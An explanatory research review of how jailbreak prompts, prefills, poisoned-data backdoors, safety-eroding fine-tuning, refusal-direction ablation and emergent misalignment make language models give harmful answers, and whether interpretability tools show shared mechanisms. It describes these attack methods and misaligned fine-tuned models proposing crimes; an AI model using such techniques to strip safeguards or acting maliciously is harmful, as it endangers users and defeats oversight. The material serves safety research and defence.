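# Do different routes to the same unwanted behaviour share internal mechanisms in language models?

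## The routes to harmful output and the tools for looking inside

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Companies that offer such models as chat assistants first train them on a vast body of text, then on examples and ratings of good conduct, which teaches them to refuse requests for dangerous or illegal help. Refusals can fail when a user words a request to get around them, when an attacker has planted a hidden trigger in the training data, or when a developer weakens them through further training, sometimes unintentionally. Training on a narrow set of bad examples can even make a model respond maliciously to harmless requests. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside neural networks, want to know whether these routes to unwanted behaviour use the same internal mechanisms, and whether one detector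 that monitors those mechanisms could catch them all.

### One request, several ways to get it answered

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who wants detailed instructions for breaking into someone's house. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a chat model from Meta whose weights anyone can download, refuses. On a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, 96.1% of its answers open with a stock refusal, either "I cannot" or "I apologize". Giving the break-in instructions instead would be harmful compliance, which each of the following routes can cause.

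A jailbreak prompt changes only the input. The attacker may rephrase the request, wrap it in a role-play, or use a search algorithm to find a string of characters to append. The search usually looks for a string that makes the model likely to open with an agreeable phrase, which is a simpler target than the full harmful answer, because a model that has begun to agree tends to continue.

A prefill supplies that opening directly. Anyone running an open-weight model controls the text it continues, so they can write the first words of its answer. When Qi and colleagues gave safety-trained models the first tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more tokens. They attributed this to safety training mainly affecting the first few tokens of an answer, where the output probabilities of safety-trained models differed most from those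 of their base versions. Prefilling a refusal had the opposite effect on the Llama-2-7B base model, which has no safety training. It gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the test requests without the prefill, but to only 2.1% when its answer had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot".

Safety training can also affect tokens later in the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged training scheme that suppresses unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 of the answer 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training does, and the resulting models resist prefills better. However, *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) reports that prefills still produced harmful answers from every recent open-weight model tested.

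A backdoor has to be planted during training. Rando and Tramèr (*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, 2023) simulated a dishonest worker among the people who rate a model's answers during training. The worker adds a secret word to harmful prompts and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. The trained model behaves well unless a prompt contains the word, in which case it answers harmful requests of any kind. With models of up to 13 billion parameters, the worker had to corrupt about 5% of the ratings. Direct fine-tuning is easier to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Success depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data, even when the clean data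 grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

Fine-tuning can erode a model's safety training without a trigger. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found that ten harmful examples and less than $0.20 in fees were enough to make OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo answer nearly any harmful instruction. With 100 examples, the share of test requests whose answers received the worst harmfulness grade rose from 1.8% to 91.8%. Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised this share. After one pass through Alpaca, a common set of everyday instructions and answers, it rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

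These are old models, but newer ones fail in much the same way when trained on harmful data. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, trained Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on ten harmful examples, after which the models gave harmful answers to between 67% and 75% of the requests in three benchmarks. The effect of harmless data looks smaller in recent work. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, saw only a modest weakening from ordinary harmless datasets.

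Refusal ablation requires no training. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a pattern in the internal activity of 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. When they erased it, the models largely stopped refusing. The method requires access to a model's internals but no examples of harmful answers.

### When nobody asked for harm

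In all these cases, somebody wants harmful instructions and the model provides them. In emergent misalignment, the model gives harmful answers that nobody asked for. Betley and colleagues (2025) first showed this by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on wrong car advice proposed robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

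Insecure code alone does not explain this. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that, in the original study, the effect did not arise when the training code was secure, or when the same sort of insecure code came with an educational purpose. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* also used training on insecure code to produce a misaligned GPT-4.1 for a different experiment.

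A control experiment by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI suggests that emergent misalignment is not just a loss of refusals. They tested a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which had been rewarded for answering every query and had never learned to refuse. Despite this compliance, it showed no general ill will. It scored only 7% on 44 questions designed to draw out malice, owing to a few narrow areas such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. When the team then fine-tuned it on incorrect answers, it became about as misaligned as the models with safety training, even though it had no refusals to lose.

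The question of shared mechanisms makes sense only once "the same behaviour" is defined. Two routes to harmful compliance can be compared directly because both end with a model answering a request that it used to refuse. Emergent misalignment is a different outcome, so any internal mechanisms it shares with either route would need a different explanation.

| Route | What the attacker or developer changes | Weights | When the harm appears |
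|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompt | The wording of the input | Unchanged | On a harmful request in that wording |
| Prefill | The opening of the answer | Unchanged | On a harmful request with that opening |
| Backdoor | The training data | Changed | When the trigger is present |
| Fine-tuning erosion | The model, by further training | Changed | On harmful requests generally |
| Refusal ablation | The activations, or the weights that produce them | Either | On harmful requests generally |
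| Emergent misalignment | The model, by training on narrow bad examples | Changed | Even on harmless questions |

The column on weights shows which comparisons a researcher can make. If the weights stay the same, the researcher can compare how one network processes two inputs. If they change, the comparison is between two networks, and a pattern that represented refusal in the first may have moved or changed its role in the second. Backdoors don't fit neatly into either group, because training installs them but an input triggers them.

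Success rates from different papers are not exactly comparable because the papers score answers differently. Arditi and colleagues used two scores, one for whether an answer contains a stock refusal phrase and one for whether a classifier rates its content as unsafe. Other teams report only one kind of score, or count only the most harmful answers. An answer that neither refuses nor says anything useful would count as a non-refusal on the first score but as safe on the second.

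### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector and adds something to it. This running total is the residual stream, and its value at a given layer and token is an activation. In simplified form, with $x_i$ for the vector at token $i$, one layer does this:

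$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \mathrm{Attn}(x_1,\dots,x_i), \qquad x_i^{\text{next}} = \tilde{x}_i + \mathrm{MLP}(\tilde{x}_i)$$

The first step is attention, in which several attention heads work in parallel, each copying information from earlier tokens to the current one. The second step, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. Since layers add to the stream instead of replacing it, what an early layer writes can stay readable many layers later, so it is reasonable to look for something like refusal at a single point in the stream.

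Weights are the numbers in the matrices that carry out these steps. They are the same for every input, but the model computes new activations each time. A jailbreak prompt therefore changes only the activations, while fine-tuning changes the weights and, through them, the activations.

Much fine-tuning research uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes an original weight matrix $W$ and learns a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. The model then computes with $W + BA$. With a rank of 16, LoRA learns about 131,000 numbers for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix instead of 16.8 million. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri used LoRA for their ten-example attack. Because LoRA limits each weight change to a few dimensions, a finding that fine-tuning changed the weights in a simple, low-dimensional way may partly reflect the choice of method.

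### Tools for reading and changing activations

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as whether a text is harmful, from a model's activations. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of an assistant's turn into the middle of harmful answers and read the activations there. The signal of harm grew clearer as the answer went on, even though the model was still writing it. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

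A difference-in-means direction comes from simple arithmetic: average the activations over one set of prompts, average them over another, and subtract. Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions,

$$r = \text{mean}(x \mid \text{harmful}) - \text{mean}(x \mid \text{harmless}),$$

and chose, among the candidates from different layers and token positions, the vector that best controlled refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to refused and non-refused prompts. Both papers speak of a refusal direction, but the first contrast mixes the harmfulness of a request with the model's decision to refuse it, and experiments on how models recognise harm show that the two can come apart.

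In steering, researchers add a direction to a model's activations while it runs, or subtract one, and check whether its behaviour changes accordingly. When Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction while Gemma 7B processed a harmless request for the health benefits of yoga, the model refused, with the explanation that yoga could be dangerous.

Researchers ablate part of a model or its activations to see what depends on it. To ablate a direction, they scale it to length one, written $\hat{r}$, and remove that component from every activation, $x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}x$. Removing the direction from every matrix that writes to the residual stream has the same effect, so refusal can be ablated temporarily, while the model runs, or permanently, by editing its weights. Researchers can also ablate individual weights. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct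 Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) set about 0.001% or less of a model's weights to zero to test whether harmful answers depend on them. They note that such a test can show that a part is necessary for a behaviour, but not that it is sufficient.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another run, or from one model into another, and measures how much of the behaviour transfers with it. Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, patched the refusal direction of an intact model into versions whose refusals they had removed, to test whether refusals would return.

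A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each of a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Researchers call these directions features and try to name each one from the texts that activate it most. Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o. They looked for features that became more active after misaligned training, then steered the model with the leading candidates to see which changed its behaviour.

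### What depends on the answer

If the routes share internals, a monitor built from known jailbreaks might also flag attacks that don't exist yet. The need for such a monitor is clearest with backdoors, which ordinary testing misses. In 2023 experiments by Qi and colleagues, a backdoored GPT-3.5 Turbo gave answers rated most harmful to 4.2% of plain harmful requests, and to 63.3% of the same requests with the trigger attached. An auditor who didn't know the trigger would have passed the model. For emergent misalignment, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI propose checking internal features as an early warning, because these sometimes revealed a problem before the model's answers did. Repairs are especially important for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can switch off an external monitor, leaving only the protection built into the weights.

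Circuit breakers are one such repair. They train a model to divert its internal representations of harmful content, so that a harmful answer breaks off regardless of what prompted it. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri compared them with their own method, which they designed specifically to protect refusals during fine-tuning. On one benchmark, after the ten-example attack, Gemma-2-9B gave harmful answers to 69% of requests with no protection, 26% with circuit breakers and about 1% with their method. The comparison calls for some caution because they were testing their own method, but the result is consistent with a general repair helping and a specific one helping more. If the routes share few internal mechanisms, each will need its own defence, and a monitor that works well on jailbreaks won't reliably detect backdoors.

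Qi and colleagues (2024) make a serious argument for a common cause. They propose that safety training is shallow, mainly affecting the first few words of an answer, and that optimised jailbreaks, prefills and fine-tuning that erodes safety all work by getting the model past those words. Their fine-tuning data fit this explanation. Training on 100 harmful examples changed the output probabilities most at the start of the answer, and six training steps raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. But these data measure only the model's output, and different internal changes could produce the same shift in the opening words. Kabir and Tiganj brought Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to near-maximal harmfulness by harmful fine-tuning, by reinforcement learning that rewarded harmful answers, and by refusal ablation. The resulting models were about equally harmful but differed in their activations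 and in how easily their refusals could be restored.

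## What it means for two routes to share a mechanism

Equally harmful models can differ internally, so similar behaviour is poor evidence of a shared mechanism. The phrase "shared mechanism" can also stand for at least five different claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim about two routes | Usual test | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| They produce similar activations | Cosine similarity or centred kernel alignment (CKA) | Whether the similarity has anything to do with harm |
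| One direction predicts the behaviour in both | Train a probe on one route, test it on the other | Whether the model uses that direction |
| One direction causes the behaviour in both | Find the direction in one model, ablate it in the other | Which parts of the model write the direction, and why |
| The same components, such as attention heads, produce it | Transplant their activations from one model into the other | Whether they do the same computation, and what feeds them |
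| The same weights produce it | Prune the weights that matter for one route, test the other, and measure the overlap with the Jaccard index | Whether those weights are specific to harm, and what else the behaviour needs |

Each claim in the table is more informative about how the model works than the one above it, but the claims don't strictly imply one another. A jailbreak prompt and a prefill run on identical weights, so in their case the last claim is about which weights matter. Two inputs could depend on the same weights and still produce quite different activations.

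### Similar activations

Cosine similarity measures whether two vectors point the same way, regardless of their length:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. A high value is hard to interpret because a model's activations tend to point in similar directions whatever the input. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that the average cosine between unrelated questions ranged from 0.79 to 0.98 across ten open-weight models. Subtracting a model's average $\mu$ from the raw cosine and dividing by $1-\mu$ corrects for this baseline. A raw cosine of 0.95 then becomes 0.76 in Aya-Expanse-8B, whose baseline is 0.79, but only 0.26 in Qwen3.5-9B, whose baseline is 0.93.

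Difference-in-means directions mostly avoid this problem, because the subtraction removes what the two sets of prompts have in common. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. A cosine of 0.3 between two directions can therefore be stronger evidence of similarity than a cosine of 0.9 between two activations. But two directions computed from the same harmful and harmless prompts may be similar partly because the prompts are the same.

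Cosine also requires the two vectors to use the same coordinates. That is reasonable for a model and a lightly fine-tuned copy of it, but not for models trained separately. For such cases Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed CKA. A researcher runs the same inputs through both models and records the activations in two matrices, $X$ and $Y$, with one row per input and each column centred on zero. The linear version is

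$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^{\top}Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. There is a more intuitive way to get the same number. For each model, make a table of the dot products between every pair of inputs, then take the cosine between the two tables. CKA is high when the inputs that one model represents as alike are also alike in the other. Rotating all of a model's activations, or rescaling them by one factor, leaves it unchanged.

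CKA can be far too high when there are few inputs. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) computed it for two unrelated sets of random numbers, with 200 inputs and 8,192 dimensions, and got 0.976. Random vectors are nearly perpendicular in so many dimensions, so each set's table of similarities between inputs is close to zero except on the diagonal, which compares each input with itself. The two diagonals are alike, which makes the score high. A corrected formula that leaves out the diagonal gave 0.001.

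Even on the corrected measure, seven pretrained language models, none derived from another, averaged 0.69, and they averaged 0.46 with random weights. So a corrected score of 0.7 between two jailbroken models from different families would not be evidence of a common failure. Two fine-tunes of one model start out identical, so their similarity is best judged against how far each has moved from the original. Kabir and Tiganj made that comparison, and they call CKA a descriptive diagnostic that cannot by itself establish whether safety representations survived. CKA also pools every dimension, so a change along one direction, such as refusal ablation, could transform behaviour while barely affecting the score.

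### Predicting and causing

Researchers test for a common predictive direction by training a probe on activations from one route and applying it to another. They usually report the AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. A probe that transfers well could be the basis of a shared detector, even if the model itself does not use that direction.

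The direction that best predicts a signal can differ from the direction that best changes it. Suppose one coordinate of an activation carries the signal plus some noise, and a second coordinate carries only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, which cancels the noise. But the best way to change the signal is to push the first coordinate alone, because pushing the second has no effect on it.

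Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, looked for this gap in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They tested a family of directions,

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average activations with and without a concept, $\Sigma$ describes how activations vary within each group, and $I$ is the identity matrix. A large $\lambda$ gives the plain difference in means, and a smaller one corrects for the variation. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, against 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. For truthfulness, however, the best probe direction had only 21% to 64% of the difference in means' steering effect, with the side effect on unrelated text held equal. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference in means. Neither concept is harm, so the size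 of the gap for harm is an open question, but a good probe clearly needs a separate causal test.

Probes also transferred better than steering directions between models. Sadeghi and Becker used neutral text to fit a linear map from each model's activations to every other model's, then used these maps to transfer the probes and steering directions. The probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance AUROC. The steering directions kept 44% to 93% of their effect and did worse than the corresponding probe in 11 of 12 cases, though imperfect maps may explain part of the loss. If transfer between routes follows the same pattern, a detector built for one route could work on another even where a steering repair does not.

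The usual causal test is cross-model ablation. If removing a direction found in one compromised model also stops the behaviour in another, the behaviour depends on that direction in both. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues suppressed emergent misalignment this way across separately fine-tuned models. However, every layer adds to the same residual stream, so different processes can write to one direction, and two routes may share a direction without sharing the processes that write to it.

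Causal tests need a random direction for comparison, because steering a model strongly in any direction disturbs it. In another experiment, Sadeghi and Becker steered the three models towards saying "I don't know". On questions the models had answered wrongly and inconsistently, this raised the share of "I don't know" replies by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. Steering in a random direction with the same side effect raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points. In Qwen, where the rises were 30 and 9 points, the random direction thus had nearly a third as much effect as the intended one.

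### Components, weights and the Jaccard index

A circuit is a set of components that together produce a behaviour. To compare two circuits, $A$ and $B$, researchers divide the number of components they have in common by the number that appear in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two circuits of ten heads with five in common have a Jaccard index of 5/15, or 0.33. The value expected by chance depends on how much of the model each circuit covers. If both are random selections of a fraction $f$ of all components, the index is about $f/(2-f)$, which is 0.05 when each covers 10% of the model and 0.0005 when each covers 0.1%. The same score is therefore much further above chance for a few neurons than for a large set of heads.

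Overlap above chance is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, so it helps to compare it with the overlap between circuits for a single task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits for variants of one task that differ in complexity, syntax or subject, and finds average overlaps of only 0.30 to 0.66. An overlap of 0.4 between two routes would fall within that range. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses a stricter check by splitting the examples of one task in half and finding a circuit from each half. The overlap between the two circuits shows how much disagreement comes from the sample alone. For backdoors, *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) reports overlaps of 0.18 to 0.43 between the heads that respond to a trigger in a given language and those that process the language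 itself, compared with almost zero for shuffled sets.

The method for finding circuits matters at least as much. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) applied two automated methods to the same tasks. The circuits the two methods found for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, whereas the circuits the first method found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Overlap scores are therefore comparable only when they come from the same method.

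A circuit may support a task even though few of its connections appear in that task's own circuit, so low overlap does not prove that two routes work separately. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) adds a functional test that keeps only one task's circuit intact, replaces activations in the rest of the network with those from an altered input, and measures how well the model still performs another task.

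Transplanting outputs between models tests function more directly. Haseeb and Tahir moved the outputs of three attention heads between misaligned fine-tunes of one model and found them partly interchangeable. But a head's output also carries differences from earlier layers, so a successful transplant doesn't show where training made the responsible change. Pruning, which Orgad and colleagues used in their experiments on harmful answers, comes closer to locating that change because it acts on the weights directly.

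### Necessity and sufficiency

A part of a model is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour stops without it, and sufficient if supplying it produces a behaviour that was absent. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains how to test both with two runs, a clean one that shows the behaviour and a corrupted one that doesn't. Copying an activation from the corrupted run into the clean one tests necessity, and copying in the opposite direction tests sufficiency.

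Knocking out an attention head and restoring it can give different answers about whether it matters. If a behaviour needs two heads at once, knocking out either one stops it, but restoring only one does nothing. If either head is enough, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but knocking one out has no effect. Real models have backup heads that partly take over when researchers knock out the usual ones, which can make a head look much less important than it is. In one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect.

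Tests of sufficiency can also mislead, because restoring one component can bring back a behaviour that was damaged elsewhere. Suppose a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using an early head and a late neuron. Restoring the neuron's activation alone brings back the right answer, because that activation already contains the result of the earlier step. Similarly, copying a late activation from an intact model might restore refusals after any of the routes, even if each had damaged a different part of the network.

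A necessary part may also be unable to produce the behaviour on its own. When Orgad and colleagues kept only the weights they had found to be necessary and set all the others to zero, the model collapsed, because producing a harmful answer also requires ordinary language ability.

### When sharing is trivial

The main reason to distrust findings of overlap is that every route depends on the same ordinary abilities. Every route to harmful compliance ends with the model writing harmful text, which takes grammar, knowledge of the subject and the ability to follow instructions. Any component that supports these abilities will show up in the circuit for every route, and disabling it will seem to block them all.

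Li and Subramani show how much the circuits for different tasks can overlap. They found circuits for six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions, in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. When they built the circuits from whole attention heads and MLP blocks, disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit. Their second method gave a gap of 5.4 points. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in all six circuits. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which attended mainly to the marker at the start of the text.

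Circuits made up of individual neurons were much more specific, with the gap rising to 29.4 points with the first method and 26.8 with the second. They were also unstable, as typically only about 4% of the neurons important for one example belonged to the set that recurred in at least half of the examples. So it is easy to support a claim that two routes use the same heads, but that claim may mean little. Evidence that they use the same neurons would mean more, but it is harder to obtain.

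One of three helpful controls is to disable the same number and kind of components at random, which shows how much any damage of that size would impair the model. Orgad and colleagues pruned random weights of matching magnitude and, separately, the weights ranked just below those they had first pruned. Neither reproduced the drop in harmful answers.

Another control is a harmless fine-tune. All fine-tuning changes a model, so two harmful fine-tunes may resemble each other only because both learned a new style of answer. Haseeb and Tahir therefore repeated their head replacement on a model trained on good medical advice, and it made almost no difference.

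The remaining check is to compare harmful requests with benign tasks. In Orgad and colleagues' work, the weights for malware requests overlapped substantially with those for physical harm and hardly at all with those for trivia questions. But trivia is a fairly easy control because it differs from harmful instructions in much more than harm. Detailed instructions for something innocent would be a closer match. The pruned models also refused harmless questions about finance more often, which suggests that the weights for harmful and benign requests are less separate near sensitive subjects.

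With many tasks or routes, a permutation test can check whether the pattern of overlaps is likely to be due to chance. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) groups tasks by domain and measures how much more tasks overlap within a domain than across domains. It then shuffles the domain labels 10,000 times to see how often chance produces a difference at least as large as the one observed.

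### A toy example

Suppose a model's safety depends on three numbers. The first, $h$, is the amount of harm the model detects in a request. The second, $r$, is its refusal signal, which normally equals $h$, and the model refuses when $r$ exceeds 1. The third, $p$, is the strength of a malicious persona and is normally 0. Four routes to unwanted behaviour interfere with this arrangement in different ways.

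| Case | $h$ | $r$ | Refuses when $r$ exceeds | $p$ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model, plain harmful request | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Refusal |
| Route A disguises the request | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | Harmful answer |
| Route B deletes the refusal signal | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Harmful answer |
| Route C raises the threshold | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | Harmful answer |
| Route D adds malice to a harmless question | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Malicious answer |

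A detector that fires when $h$ is above 1 catches B and C. A detector for registered harm without refusal, which fires when $h$ is above 1 and $r$ is below 1, catches only B. A detector that fires when $p$ is above 1 catches only D. None of the three catches A, because the disguise works before the model has registered any serious harm.

Route C has the same $h$, $r$ and $p$ as the intact model refusing a plain request, and only the threshold differs. A detector that reads only these three numbers can therefore flag both cases or neither. To tell them apart, it would need access to the model's answer or its weights.

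B and C share a direction that predicts harmful requests, since $h$ is 2 in both, but the harmful answer has a different cause in each. Copying $r$ from the intact model, run on the same request, sets $r$ to 2. This restores refusal in B, where the threshold is still 1, but not in C, where the threshold is 3. Adding 3 to $r$ would produce a refusal in all four routes, but it would also make the intact model refuse every harmless question. A repair that works on every route is therefore not, on its own, evidence of a common cause.

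## How a model recognises harm and how it refuses

In 2024, a single direction in the residual stream seemed to explain why chat models refuse requests, but later experiments found that several directions control refusal and that models detect harm separately from the decision to refuse. Both findings bear on whether different routes to the same unwanted behaviour must share internal mechanisms.

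### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues computed their difference in means at every layer for each of the template tokens that follow a user's instruction, such as the marker that opens the assistant's turn. They then tested these candidates on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions. They chose the candidate, $r$, that best stopped refusals when they removed it and best caused them when they added it, with little change to the model's other behaviour.

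To remove the direction permanently, they edited every matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream. This works because projecting $r$ out of a sum is the same as projecting it out of each term:

$$W' = (I - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top})W$$

Since $\hat{r}$ has length one, $\hat{r}^{\top}W' = 0$, so the edited model can't write anything along $\hat{r}$. The edit costs less than $5 in compute for a model with 70 billion parameters.

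Removing the direction stopped most refusals in the 13 chat models, and adding it at a single layer caused refusals. General ability hardly changed. The edited Llama-3 70B scored 79.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, down from 79.9%. Its score on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, fell from 61.8% to 59.5%.

The edit worked less well on some models. On another benchmark, Qwen 7B gave harmful answers to 79.2% of requests after the edit, but Llama-2 7B did so for only 22.6%. Llama-2's figure rose to 79.9% without its default system prompt, the instructions placed before each conversation. Evidently, something other than this direction could still keep Llama-2 from giving harmful answers. Arditi and colleagues presented their result as proof that such a direction exists, and cautioned that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

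### More than one direction

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by optimisation. They started from a random vector and adjusted it towards three goals: removing it should make the model answer harmful requests, adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it should leave answers to harmless requests unchanged. In seven models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, removing the resulting directions stopped refusals about as well as removing the difference-in-means direction. The drop in TruthfulQA scores was 40% smaller on average, which suggests that the difference-in-means direction also represents things other than refusal.

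They then looked for whole regions of refusal directions. A refusal cone of $N$ dimensions contains every combination

$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

of $N$ perpendicular vectors $b_i$, except the one in which every $\lambda_i$ is zero. Every direction in the cone should control refusal. The team tested 256 random directions from each cone and found working cones of up to five dimensions in all the models. The weakest directions became less effective as they added dimensions, especially in the smaller models.

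Perpendicular directions can still influence each other. Removing one at an early layer changes the input to all later layers, which may then produce less of the other. Wollschläger's team observed this effect and adopted a stricter criterion. Two directions are representationally independent if removing either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged at every layer. The team found several such directions, each less effective than the last but still clearly better than a random vector. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several at once stopped more refusals than removing one, and removing four or more stopped more than removing the original direction. Combining difference-in-means directions from different layers did not help.

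This is good evidence that refusal can be controlled in several partly separate ways, but weaker evidence that it involves separate mechanisms. The team optimised every direction towards the same target answers, which they had generated using the original refusal direction, so the directions could be different ways of influencing one process.

Models also refuse for different reasons. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including safety refusals and refusals of requests that were too vague or assumed the model had a human body. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost perpendicular. Strong steering along any of them still made the model refuse at least 92% of harmful prompts and 93% of harmless ones. The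 choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusal, with some directions producing legal warnings and others producing reminders that the model is not human. The pattern was similar with weaker steering, which is a better test because any two directions will look alike when refusal rates are this high.

Removal revealed larger differences. The table gives the share of refusals that disappeared on a common set of test prompts.

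| Direction removed | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the 11 | 0% to 14.1% | 14.1% to 39.1% | 0.9% to 73.5% |
| One computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds | 81.1% | 69.5% | 87.1% |

The mixed direction is still a single vector, so one direction can stop most refusals if it comes from a varied enough sample. Sparse autoencoder features from Gemma and Llama help explain this. Joad and colleagues found a small core of features shared by the different kinds of refusal, and many others specific to a subject or style. A direction taken from one kind of refusal mixes the core with those specific features.

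### Recognising harm without refusing

The difference in activations between harmful and harmless prompts could reflect the model's assessment of the request or its decision to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to separate the two. They had noticed that chat models refuse far less often without the template tokens after the instruction, which suggests that refusal forms at those tokens. They therefore compared activations at the instruction's last token with those at the whole prompt's last token in Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.

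The most informative cases were the models' mistakes. When a model answered a harmful request, its activations at the end of the instruction resembled those for other harmful requests, but by the end of the prompt they resembled those for harmless requests that it had answered. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the opposite pattern. The activations thus seemed to depend on harmfulness at the end of the instruction and on refusal at the end of the prompt. But these results could also mean that, by the end of the prompt, the model had misjudged how harmful the requests were.

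Zhao and colleagues tested this by steering models with a harm direction, computed at the end of the instruction, and a refusal direction, computed at the end of the prompt. Adding either one made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't distinguish the two. They then appended a question to each request, asking the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the request could cause harm. For a request about making a cake, adding the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For a request about making a bomb, subtracting the harm direction could change the answer from "Certainly" to "No". The cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1 in Llama-2.

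The experiment clearly shows that the directions do different things. It is weaker evidence on whether the refusal direction leaves the model's assessment intact, because this direction makes words like "No" more likely regardless.

A harm reading from a single token can also be misleading. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) repeated the measurement in models from 75 training runs, and in 71 of them it attributed the differences in readings between prompts to the token that ended the instruction. Some signal remained after correcting for that token, since the corrected readings from identically trained models still had an average correlation of 0.74.

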